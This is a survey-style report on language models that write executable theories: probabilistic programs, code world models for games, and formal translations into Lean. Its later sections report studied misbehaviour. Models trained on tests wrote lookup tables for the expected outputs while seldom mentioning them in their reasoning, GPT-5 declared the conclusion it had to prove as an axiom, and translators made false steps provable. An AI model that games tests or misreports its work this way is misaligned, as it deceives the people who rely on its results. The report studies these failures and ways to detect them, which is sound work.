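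Murphy also tested MDA on simulated patients with diabetes. Each patient had 13 hidden variables, and MDA saw only noisy readings of glucose and insulin. It observed two six-hour episodes and chose the meals and insulin doses for four more. Then it forecast the same patient's response to new combinations, this time averaging over its theories. MDA predicted glucose better than the other methods but only tied with simpler statistical models on insulin.

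A third test, on simulated neurons whose behaviour is partly random, shows why a theory may need random choices. In one comparison, Murphy scored two candidate mechanisms on noisy recordings. When the noise was strong, a calculation that ignored the neuron's internal randomness favoured the wrong mechanism with high confidence, while one that simulated the randomness favoured the right mechanism at every noise level.

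On all three tests, Murphy also had the language model predict results directly from the data, without writing a theory. The language model did worse than MDA, even when it had the data from MDA's own experiments. This is close to a direct comparison of the two arrangements that this report began with, except that MDA used far more numerical computation and, on the glucose test, started with four ready-made models that the language model did not have.

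Good inference can't do much with little data. In another test, the language model wrote whole probabilistic programs to predict which of six students would answer which of six questions correctly. The programs ranged from one with a single success rate for everyone to ones with a separate ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. MDA saw only eight answers, and most of the weight stayed on the program with a single success rate, even though the simulated students differed. Its predictions were no better than those of a rival system that keeps one program at a time. In a larger version with 16 students, 12 questions and a fixed menu of five programs, the weight moved to the correct program as answers accumulated.

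Other researchers are also combining language models with Bayesian inference. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find scientific simulators that fit existing data. *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data and the samples from inference out of the language model's input. The model writes code to examine them, so the system can handle datasets too large for the model to read.

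### Weights are relative to the list

On the diabetes test, one theory of a patient ended up with 99.81% of the weight. MDA makes the weights in its pool add up to 1 and, as Murphy notes, reserves none for theories that nobody has proposed, so this figure is not the probability that the theory is true. In one chemistry run, a single law held more than 90% of the weight after eight measurements. After 15, its fit had become poor, and a law that the language model had just proposed replaced it as the leading law and sharply reduced the error.

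The language model can also affect the weights indirectly, because it often sets the range of values allowed for each constant and may do so after seeing the data. When MDA averages over that range, halving it around the values that fit best can nearly double the theory's weight, which is about the same effect as shortening the program by one bit. Murphy therefore describes the weights as approximate and does not treat them as calibrated probabilities that a theory is true. One remedy would be to fix the ranges before seeing any results.

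The sensor example shows how much a missing theory can matter. Suppose we add theory C, which is as long as theory B and differs only in setting the chance of failure on a wet day to 0.6. The ten days of data are more probable under theory C than under either of the others, so theory C gets 58% of the weight. The predicted chance of failure on a wet day rises from 22.3% to 44.3%.

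## Learning an executable model of an environment from observation

On its chemistry test, the Model Discovery Agent learned how one quantity depends on seven inputs. An AI agent that has to act needs a broader theory of how its whole environment responds to its actions. A code world model is such a theory, written as a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent can try out a plan by running the program repeatedly, without making any real moves.

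### Propose, run, compare, revise

Suppose an agent controls a piece on a row of numbered squares and has recorded three attempts to move right. The piece went from square 2 to 3, then from 3 to 4, and then stayed at 4. A language model proposes a program with one rule:

```
if action == "right": return x + 1
```

The system runs this program on the three records. The first two predictions are correct, but for the third the program returns 5 and the record shows 4. The system reports the failure to the language model, which changes the rule to "return min(x + 1, 4)", in effect adding a wall after square 4.

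All three records now match the program, but they would also match one in which the piece has only enough energy for two moves to the right. A good next experiment is to move the piece left and then try to move it right again, because the first program predicts that it will move and the second predicts that it won't.

The whole loop looks like this:

```
records = some observed transitions (state, action, next state)
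program = the language model's first attempt
repeat:
    run program on every transition in records
    if any prediction is wrong:
        show the language model the program and the failures
        program = the language model's revised version
    else:
        use program to plan a route to the goal,
            or to a situation with little evidence
        carry out the plan, adding each transition to records
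        stop at the first wrong prediction
```

WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, is one of two systems from 2024 that established this approach. It gathers its own data by interacting with the environment, writes a Python program from that data, and uses the program to plan. When a new transition contradicts the program, WorldCoder revises it. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldCoder as keeping its candidate programs in a tree and choosing which to revise next by Thompson sampling. This method draws a random score for each candidate, with high scores more likely for more promising ones, and picks the candidate with the highest score. Programs that fail many tests are therefore still revised occasionally, which helps when further revisions to the leading candidate don't improve it.

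Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, instead start from a fixed set of recorded data. In their method, GIF-MCTS, a language model writes and debugs the program, guided by Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly extends the branches that have scored best so far but keeps trying others. The program then predicts the environment's behaviour, so the language model doesn't have to.

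### Board and card games

Lehrach and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried the loop on ten two-player games. They invented four, so the language model could not have seen them in training. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the written rules and the records of five matches played with random moves. It wrote functions for the legal moves, the result of each move, what each player can see, the rewards and when the game ends. The system turned every recorded move into automatic tests and sent failures back to Gemini, with a limit of 500 calls.

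In five of the games, both players can see everything. The system checked the finished programs on 10,000 new transitions per game. They made no errors in four of these games, including an invented variant of chess, and were right 99.93% of the time in backgammon. The average number of calls to Gemini ranged from 2 to 17 per game.

In games with hidden information, the system must also reason about what a player can't see. Gemini wrote a second program that proposes a history of the game, including the hidden cards. The system replays that history through the first program and checks that it produces what the player saw. A history that passes this check is possible, but the second program may still propose some possible histories too often and others too rarely.

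| Game | Transitions predicted correctly | Proposed histories that fit | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues suspect that gin rummy failed because its scoring has many stages. The results in the table also depend on the five practice records revealing the hidden cards. Without that information, the share of histories that fit fell to 67% in bargaining and 10% in gin rummy.

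Before each move, a planner uses the program to simulate 1,000 continuations. This system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. Many of the wins were forfeits, though, because players had to work out which moves were legal and an illegal move lost the game. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of the 200 games of invented chess. Connect Four is better evidence for the value of planning, because the system won all 200 games and only three of those wins were forfeits.

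The system also played a stronger opponent, the same planner running the game's true code. Lehrach and colleagues describe the system and this opponent as about equally good in the five games without hidden information. Their detailed results mostly agree, but in backgammon the system won only 7% or 8% of its games, depending on who went first. Its program predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, so either rare errors badly weakened its play or something else did.

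### Accurate models that lose

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed how rare errors can be damaging. The study added one rule to an invented chess game from Lehrach and colleagues. If both generals survive for 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins, instead of the game ending in a draw. This rule decided 2.5% of games played at random but about half of the games between competent players, because those games last longer.

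GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs from a description that left out the extra rule. The system accepted a program if it reproduced every transition in about 40 random games. If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, the probability that N games contain no example of it is:

(1 − r)^N = 0.9747^40 ≈ 0.36

Nine of 20 programs passed, each with a measured accuracy of 100%, because the sample in each case happened to contain no example of the rule. Counting draws as half a win, planners using these nine programs won 34.5% of their games against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.9% when both planners had the true rules. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and planners using them won 47.1%.

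The nine programs may have had other flaws, so Aguilar Martín isolated the effect of the missing rule by comparing hand-written programs that differed only in that rule, over 2,400 games each. The program without the rule won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for the program with it.

Accuracy on sampled transitions hides this problem for two reasons. First, the sample comes from random play, which seldom reaches the positions that a good planner aims for. Second, accuracy counts every transition equally. Even in the planner's own search, the missing rule affected fewer than 1% of the positions visited, so the faulty program was right more than 98% of the time, but those few positions decided who won.

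Aguilar Martín also proved a limit on how much a faulty program can change a planner's win rate. If two copies of a planner make the same random choices, but one uses the true program and the other a faulty one, their games are identical until a search consults the faulty part. So the difference in their win rates can't exceed the probability that this happens at some point in a game. The searches include positions that the planner considers but never reaches, so a good test has to sample from them too.

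The expected harm from checking only random games is the cost of missing the rule times the probability of missing it:

expected loss = 9.1 points × (1 − r)^N

With 40 games this is about 3.3 points. A 95% chance of seeing this rule at least once would require 117 random games. For a rule that decides one random game in 1,000, it would require about 3,000.

The formula assumes that the language model learns the rule once the sample contains an example, but in these experiments it never did. With 200 games in each batch and a new batch for every revision, all 40 programs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini still lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had omitted the correct results, and added them. Another 12 programs still lacked the rule, although nine of them got almost everything else right. When the description included the rule, the model coded it correctly on the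 first attempt.

Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules rather than inferring them. This may be specific to the set-up, because the models had a description that looked complete, which may have discouraged them from adding to it. In the ARC-AGI-3 work described below, GPT-5.4 worked out the rules of other games without a description when it could experiment and run its own code.

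Some games are small enough to avoid the problem by testing every position. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a synthesized program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. In larger games, even a little competent play can make a test much stronger. In Beacon, a game built to show this, a faulty program for inferring hidden information passed a test on 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. That planner had the true rules. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have them, so it can only compare its program with the results of its own play, as in the last two lines of the loop.

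### Many small laws

The loop as described also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a zombie sometimes steps left and sometimes right, any program that predicts a single outcome will eventually fail a test, and no revision will fix it. PoE-World, by Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), handles chance by combining many small programs, which they call experts. Each expert gives probabilities for what happens next, and the system multiplies them:

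P(s′|s, a) ∝ p₁(s′|s, a)^θ₁ × p₂(s′|s, a)^θ₂ × …

Here s is the state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The system learns the weights θ from data, and an expert with a weight of 0 has no effect.

Suppose one expert predicts that a zombie will chase the player, and gives 80% for left and 20% for right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Another predicts that the zombie will keep going the same way, and gives 60% and 40%, or 1.5 to 1. If both weights are 1, the combined odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, so the probability of left is about 86%. Lowering the first weight to 0.5 changes that expert's odds to √4 = 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 2 × 1.5 = 3 to 1, or 75%.

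An equal average of the two experts, like the averages for the sensor, would give 70%. Averaging suits rival theories, of which at most one is right, while multiplying suits laws that can all hold at once. When those laws favor the same outcome, multiplying can give it a higher probability than any of them does alone. Both methods use fixed arithmetic to compute the prediction from the programs and their weights.

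PoE-World's own tests used Atari games. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the team's system, OneLife, in a more varied environment called Crafter-OO. The team rebuilt Crafter, a survival game with crafting and combat, so that a program could read the game's complete state. OneLife gets a single episode to explore Crafter-OO, with no goals or rewards, and the agent can die.

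In OneLife, a language model writes laws, each with a precondition and an effect. The precondition determines when the law applies, for instance when a zombie is near the player. The effect gives probabilities for a few variables, such as the zombie's position. To predict a variable, OneLife combines only the laws that apply at that moment and whose effects include that variable.

The same restriction applies to learning. After each transition, OneLife adjusts the laws' weights to make the observed result more probable, but each variable affects only the weights of laws that helped predict it. For example, a zombie's movement doesn't change the weight of a law about the player's inventory. This matters with so little data because one transition in Crafter can change many things at once for unrelated reasons.

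Khan and colleagues tested the models by mixing the true next state with impossible ones and having each model rank them by probability. Each ranking's score is 1 divided by the rank of the true state. OneLife beat PoE-World on 16 of 23 game mechanics. OneLife's model was also useful for planning, because simulating different strategies in it identified the better ones for tasks with several steps. However, Crafter-OO shows the model everything that affects the next state, unlike many environments.

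### Hidden variables

In the row of squares, the piece's energy would be a hidden variable. Two situations with the piece on square 3 could look the same, but moving right would work in only one of them. A program can represent this by keeping a record of the energy used, provided that the language model includes one in the code.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, attempted this for four Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the data about objects on the screen omit the edges of platforms, the points where the player can step onto a ladder and the distance at which a skull kills. Mind-Studio looks for the most informative transitions, such as those where objects touch, appear or vanish, and gives them to a language model, which writes one complete program with an explicit order of priority for when several mechanisms apply at once.

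To test a program, Dong and colleagues held down one action for eight frames (16 in *Skiing*) in both the program and the real game, then checked whether the player ended up on the same pixel. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Mind-Studio's program matched the game for 48.7% of the actions the agent chose, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. Using Mind-Studio's predictions, the agent reached five of eight subgoals.

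The comparison is less one-sided than those percentages suggest. PoE-World's own planner did not finish in the time allowed, so Dong and colleagues used PoE-World's predictions with a different planner. Mind-Studio's language model also received a file describing the game, which could include the coordinates of the maze walls, so it did not have to learn everything from observation. PoE-World was more accurate on recorded random play in *Alien*. Even in its best-known result, Mind-Studio got the player's position wrong more than half the time after eight frames. Sending failures back for another round of the loop gave inconsistent gains, so Dong and colleagues used the best of the first-round programs.

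### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games without instructions. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, chooses actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. Experiments count as actions, so a program that can replace some of them can improve the score. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

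*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to maintain a Python model of each game. A verifier replays every recorded action and requires the program to reproduce every cell of the resulting picture. Another tool runs a plan in both the program and the game at the same time, and stops when the two pictures differ. The agent is regularly prompted to replace special cases with general rules. It solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.3% with GPT-5.4.

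*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extends WorldCoder in two ways. It keeps notes in ordinary language for ideas that are too vague to code, such as a suspicion that colour matters. It also counts how often each effect followed when the agent tried an action on a type of object in a given context. If an effect occurred C times in n attempts and there are m possible effects, its estimated probability is (C + 1)/(n + m). The system then measures uncertainty by computing the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

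Suppose clicking a tile can either change its colour or do nothing. After six clicks that all changed the colour, the estimated probabilities are 7/8 and 1/8, and the entropy is 0.54. After three clicks that changed the colour and three that did nothing, the entropy is 1. Courtis and colleagues assume that the games involve no chance, so mixed results mean that the program leaves out a variable that affects the outcome. OPINE-World searches for a variable that separates the clicks that changed the colour from those that did nothing, and directs the agent to explore where the outcome is still uncertain. The entropy is 0.92 after a single click, so the measure also picks out actions that the agent has barely tried.

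With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World solved 20 of the 25 games and scored 78.4%, compared with 1.5% for the same model alone. Without the counts, the score fell by 20.2 points.

These results don't show how much the executable program contributed. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared versions of the earlier agent with different parts included. The simplest version only had to keep a written description of the game. Successive versions added a program, then prompts to simplify it, then a fixed format with exact checks against the records. The table shows each version's score.

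| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | + program | + simplification | + exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program, without any other change, lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with exact checks always scored highest, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the description-only version. Each version played each game once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The description-only agent could still write short scripts, so the comparison measures only the effect of maintaining a full model in code.

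A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, could finish every game without having to maintain a program. The description-only version completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0%, taking 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with exact checks also completed every level and scored 98.8% with 55% fewer actions than the baseline, but it used more than three times as much computation as the description-only version. The games were public before the model's release, so some of them may have been in its training data.

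None of these versions of Rodionov's agent is faithful by construction. The agent writes the program and chooses the actions, but nothing forces it to follow the program's predictions. In the first study it could bypass the tool that carries out plans, and in the second its instructions did not mention that tool. If the program contains a wrong rule and the agent makes a bad move, the rule may not have caused the move. In the system by Lehrach and colleagues, the planner chooses every move by running the program, so anyone can trace a bad move to the program or to the limits of the search.

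### When the model is given

Sometimes an environment's source code is available, so its program doesn't need to be learned. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the code of environments ranging from StarCraft battles to grid mazes. The agent read the code and wrote a policy, a program that takes an observation and returns an action. It could revise the policy after trying it out or studying recorded data.

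These policies matched or beat ones from conventional reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. They needed far less experience, and some tasks needed no trials at all. The finished policy runs without a language model, so its code fully accounts for each action. But unlike a world model, a policy specifies what to do in a situation and need not predict what will follow. The agent's reasons for expecting a rule to work came from reading the source code, and that reasoning was never itself run as code.

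### Theories as sentences

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for language-model agents, sort them by what computes the next state. In the systems above that learn a code world model, the language model is the program's author and an interpreter does the computing. In the other group, the language model computes the next state itself. (A program that calls a neural network for some of its steps falls somewhere between the two.)

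*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the second group, although its learning loop resembles the one for programs. One language model proposes theories as English sentences. A second model takes the theories, the current state and an action, and gives a probability for each possible next state. The system scores a set of theories by how probable they make the recorded transitions, and searches for better sets with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. A third component explores the environment to find transitions that the current theories predict badly.

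Levy and colleagues tested WorldLLM in a text game where water makes seeds grow, and grown plants feed young animals. Both language models were copies of Phi-3-mini, a small model. On their scale, 0 means predictions were no better with the theories than without them, and 1 means they were perfect throughout the run. For growing plants, the score was 0.81 when the data had the same mix of transitions as the test and 0.34 when the data came from random exploration. Data from an explorer trained to seek surprising transitions gave a score of 0.62, and data from one trained to look for places where the predictions were changing gave −0.07.

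The sentences can influence the predictions, but they don't determine them. In the notation used earlier, WorldLLM computes y = f(x, h), with a neural network as f. "Water makes seeds grow" doesn't settle what happens if the player pours water on a plant that has already grown. A program has to return some answer or crash, and either way the code shows why. Phi-3-mini fills the gap from its training, and nothing in the theory records how. A different language model could read the same sentence and make a different prediction. The scoring also doesn't establish whether a theory is true, because it would accept a false or meaningless sentence that happened to push Phi-3-mini towards the right answers.

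## What running the program does not guarantee

A program determines its own predictions, which an English sentence such as "Water makes seeds grow" does not. But a program can determine a prediction without being a sensible account of the problem. Here are three programs for the Lego puzzle:

```
program 1:   raised = 8 * 20 + 5
             sold   = raised / 15
             left   = 13 - sold

program 2:   left = 2

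program 3:   left = 15 - 13
```

All three programs run without errors and return 2, and in each case running the program produces the answer. Program 2 contains no reasoning, so whatever led the language model to 2 happened before it wrote the code. Program 3 looks like a calculation, but it subtracts a number of Lego sets from a price in dollars.

### Why the model wrote this program

Lyu and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim the translation stage is interpretable. Their solver shows how the answer follows from the program, but nothing shows why the model wrote that program. In the pear example, a reader can see that the density of 0.6 determined the answer, but not whether the model remembered that figure, guessed it, or chose a number below 1 because it already expected the pear to float.

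The influences that distort chains of thought can also affect a translation. Suppose a user remarks that the man surely sold all his Lego sets, and the model then writes "sold = 13". The program faithfully explains the answer 0, but it contains no trace of the remark. An experimenter could detect the influence with the method Young used on chains of thought, by asking the question with and without the remark and comparing the two programs, but this only works for influences that somebody thinks to test.

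Such an influence can change the answer only by changing the program, so a reader who checks every line against the question can catch the error without knowing its cause.

### Answers written into the program

A model trained to pass tests may learn to write the expected results into its code. Jia and colleagues trained two Gemma 3 models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, to repair faulty programs. Each prompt contained the faulty code and some tests, and the training rewarded programs that passed those tests. A model could earn the reward by fixing the fault or by writing a lookup table that pairs each tested input with its expected output.

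The models learned to write lookup tables. Their pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests. Under ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned the table in the reasoning they wrote before the code. Three of the four modified training methods made them mention it much more often. The steadiest of these updates the network's weights directly from only the written reasoning, not the prompt or the answer. None of the methods stopped the models from writing the tables.

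The code was more informative than the reasoning that accompanied it. Simple pattern-matching rules were enough to find the tables, and the hidden tests also revealed them.

Logic problems allow a less obvious version of this, because the model writes the formal premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for it in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from English premises. The models translated each problem into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker verifies every step of a proof but accepts any axiom the model declares, so a model can "prove" a conclusion by declaring it as an axiom.

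Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and the proof in one pass. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the answer they had been told to prove. When they could choose the answer freely and gave a definite one, it was right 94% to 98% of the time. Among the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues examined, 34.7% had an unfaithful translation when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, compared with 16.0% without the hint, but these are only 17 and 12 cases.

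Splitting the work into two stages made things worse. The model first translated the premises and the conclusion, then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues had another language model classify 105 of these additions, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof.

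DeepSeek-R1 made its errors in the first stage and almost never added axioms in the second. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test was that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event. It had no rule connecting the two, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which left nothing to prove. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial."

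The inference from Tokyo to the Olympics is reasonable if the games were held there, and the expected answer was "true". But DeepSeek-R1 made the inference during translation, so the proof doesn't record it. GPT-5 answered "uncertain" even though the checker had accepted its proof. The models in this experiment wrote their own final answers beside the proofs, so an answer could disagree with its proof, and the system was not faithful by construction.

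### Tests for bent translations

Comparing the two stages revealed the axioms GPT-5 had added. The model was instructed to leave the translation alone, but it also had to return the complete code, so it could change the translation. Software could have prevented this by keeping the saved translation and accepting only the proof from the second stage. Neither measure would catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because its translation was the same in both stages.

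Kim and colleagues also asked the models to prove each conclusion true in one run and false in another. If both proofs succeed and the premises are consistent, at least one translation must be wrong. On FOLIO, whose problems were written by experts, when both proofs succeeded the cause was usually a fault in the problem, such as contradictory premises. On the second dataset, the test revealed 27 cases of unfaithful translation. The test can't catch a model that makes the same mistranslation in both runs, because then at most one of the two proofs can succeed.

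In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) used false statements instead. They took 12,784 correct steps from written solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model make each one false with a small change. Eight translation systems put both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute the translations. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the program proved the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction.

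One example started from 3^x = 5 and reached the value 45. When the researchers changed 45 to 51, which made the step false, the translator Kimina declared x a natural number, although it had declared x a real number in the original version. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows logically from an assumption that can't be true. The false step therefore became a provable theorem, and the only sign of the error was the type of x.

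All four translators trained specifically for this work often made silent corrections, and those that did best on correct steps made the most. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training to produce provable statements is the cause. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer silent corrections.

A system could run the same test on a user's own problem by altering one claim and checking that the translation becomes false. The alteration must make the claim false, and language-model judges thought that about 98% of those in FaithformBench did. Passing the test is still only weak evidence that a translation is faithful. Cornish and colleagues describe a toy translator that would get a perfect score while discarding the content of every step, because it writes 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. It would also need some hidden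 way to decide which steps were valid, so it is the logical counterpart of "left = 2".

### Where each number came from

Another repair is to make the program record the source of every constant. Faithful CoT does part of this in its comments, where a "support" entry for each subquestion either quotes the problem or gives an outside fact, such as that a week has seven days. Similarly, the prompt examples in Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM pair each formula with the sentence it translates.

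These records would be more useful if fixed software checked them. For the Lego puzzle, the software could require every constant to appear in the question. It would then reject "left = 2", because the question doesn't contain the number 2, but accept "left = 15 - 13". If each number also carried its unit, the software could reject that program too, because sets can't be subtracted from dollars.

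Facts from outside the question are harder to check. The density of a pear is not in the question, so the record can only list a reference work or note that the figure came from the model's memory. Even that note helps, because the reader then knows which number to look up. But a record of constants gives little information about the rules that connect them. In the Olympics example, every name in DeepSeek-R1's translation had a source in the text.

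### Names and comments

Names, like comments, are for human readers and need not match what the code does:

```
# risk of returning to hospital within 30 days
risk = age / 100
if risk > 0.7: return "keep in hospital"
```

This program keeps everyone over 70, but a reader could easily conclude that it keeps patients who are likely to need treatment again. The interpreter skips the comment and uses the name "risk" only to find a stored value, so replacing "risk" with "q" throughout doesn't change the output.

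The comments in Faithful CoT are meant to help people who can't program. But in their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not constrain the comments to match the code, and the users who rely most on the comments are the least able to notice a mismatch.

Lyu and colleagues also had people judge the reasoning chains that had led to correct answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, the raters considered only 66.7% of these chains fully correct. A flawed chain can easily reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question. If the model had wrongly given the pear a density of 0.3, the program would still have correctly answered that it doesn't sink.

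In a logical theory, the name of a predicate (a property or relation) is often its only link to the world. One FOLIO problem asked about "a design by Max", and DeepSeek-R1 translated this with a predicate called "Adores", so the formula was about designs that Max adores. This reading appeared in the model's written reasoning, but the language model Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the mistake. If DeepSeek-R1 had called the same predicate "DesignedBy", the proof would have been equally valid and the mistake even harder to see.

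The solver also can't tell when two names refer to the same thing. In an example from Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote WildTurkey(eastern) where it needed a predicate called EasternWildTurkey. A person would recognize the same bird in both names, but the formula didn't connect properly with the rest of the theory.

One possible repair is to have a model translate the program back into words, then compare the result with the original question. The model should not be given the question or the comments, because it could repeat them instead of describing the code. For the hospital program, it would also help to replace the names with neutral ones first. A model given only "q = a / 100" and the rule about 0.7 has to describe the calculation and can't call q a risk.

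Back-translation doesn't work as well for logic. With neutral names, a theory about designs and admirers turns into statements like "everything that is P is also Q", which nobody can compare with the question, but if the original names are kept, the translator has to trust them. Someone must also notice any difference between the back-translation and the question, and a language model may not, as the judge in the study by Kim and colleagues shows. In the 3^x example, a good back-translation would begin "for every natural number x", but a hurried reader could miss the word "natural".

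### Programs too long to read

A program can be accurate and honestly named but still too long for anyone to understand. In principle, someone could write out a neural network as a program of billions of multiplications and additions. Running it would produce exactly the network's answers, so it would count as a faithful explanation under the definition used for executable theories, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. Execution alone therefore doesn't distinguish an executable theory from a neural network. The theory also has to be short or well organized enough for people to work out what it implies.

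A program's length is an imperfect measure of how hard it is to understand. A lookup table with 10,000 entries takes one sentence to describe, while a reader may need hours to understand 200 lines in which every condition depends on several others. Still, length is easy to measure, and a system can penalize it with the prior weight of 2^(−length) from the sensor example.

The penalty also discourages lookup tables if there are enough tests. Suppose a general rule takes 200 bits to write and each entry in a table takes 20. The table and the rule are equally long at 10 tests. With 5 tests, the table needs 100 bits, so the penalty favours it by a factor of 2^100. With 20 tests, the table needs 400 bits, and the penalty favours the rule by a factor of 2^200.

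A program written for a single question is the extreme case. "left = 2" is much shorter than the three lines that derive the answer, and both fit the one question. A length penalty would therefore encourage the model to hard-code its answer. It could also encourage the model to leave out an exception that matters in rare cases, like the chess rule in Aguilar Martín's experiments.

### Answers from a fallback

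How often Logic-LM falls back on chain of thought depends heavily on which model writes the programs. On the law school test, only 11.3% of GPT-3.5's first programs ran, about a third of the share for GPT-4. Letting the models repair their programs raised the shares to 21.8% for GPT-3.5 and 39.8% for GPT-4, so Logic-LM with GPT-4 still fell back on chain of thought for about three fifths of the questions.

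The simplest remedy is to give no answer when the program fails, as Moxia does when none of its routes fits a problem. We can estimate the effect from the results Pan and colleagues report for GPT-4 without repair. About 75 of the 231 programs ran, and 45 of those gave the right answer. With the fallback, the system got about 99 questions right. Removing the fallback would have lost 54 right answers but prevented about 102 wrong ones. A user who wants the extra answers can keep the fallback if the system labels every answer with the method that produced it.

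Fallbacks can also be inside the program, where such a label wouldn't reveal them. Python code often catches an error and returns a default value. Datalog by default treats anything it can't derive as false. Suppose the model had recorded the density of "pears" and then asked whether "pear" sinks. The interpreter would have found no density for "pear" and answered no. That is the right answer, but it would also have answered no for a "cannonball" with no recorded density. Fixed software can guard against this by requiring a positive derivation for "no" as well as for "yes", and reporting "unknown" when it finds neither.

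### Fixing the theory before the question

Most of these faults are easier to commit when the model already knows the question. Let f(x) be the answer that a network would give to question x without writing a program. If it reads x first, it can write a program h that consists only of "return" followed by that answer. Then

E(h, x) = f(x)

whatever f is. The requirement to write a program rules out no pattern of answers at all. The network could give contradictory answers to two related questions, and each would have its own faithful program.

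Now suppose that the network must submit one program h before it learns the questions x₁, x₂, … . The predictions are then

y₁ = E(h, x₁), y₂ = E(h, x₂), …

with the same h every time. The network can't tailor h to any one answer, and a change that fixes one prediction may spoil others. If each question is a fair yes-or-no question and h contains nothing relevant, the chance of getting k answers right is 2^(−k). For 20 questions, this is about one in a million.

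Unlike a program written for one question, a theory makes predictions about cases its author has not seen, and those cases can count for or against it. The program makes only one prediction, which its author may have known before writing it.

For the Lego puzzle, a program fixed in advance would have to take the numbers as inputs:

```
sets_left(start, price, games, game_price, change):
    sold = (games * game_price + change) / price
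    return start - sold
```

If the man starts with 20 sets instead of 13, this program returns 9. "left = 2" would still return 2, and "15 - start", the general form of the third program, would return −5. The test must rerun the same program, because a model that could write a new one for each version of the puzzle could hard-code each answer.

What an author knows when writing a program matters more than whether the program was written before the test. The lookup tables in the experiment by Jia and colleagues existed before anyone ran the visible tests, but the models had seen those tests in the prompt. The hidden tests exposed the tables because the models hadn't seen them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the first stage fixed the premises before the proof, but the translator had already seen the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 would have had no reason to replace Tokyo with the Olympics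 if it had translated the sentence without seeing that the question was about the Olympics.

GPT-5's more literal translation of the premise was useless for the proof without a rule connecting places with events. A translator that doesn't know the question has to include many such rules in case one is needed.

Some systems described earlier meet part of this condition. Faithful CoT's rules about family relationships are in place before the model reads a story, so the model can influence the answer only through the facts it extracts. A code world model exists before the planner uses it on a new position. The Model Discovery Agent reuses a pool of theories for new experiments.

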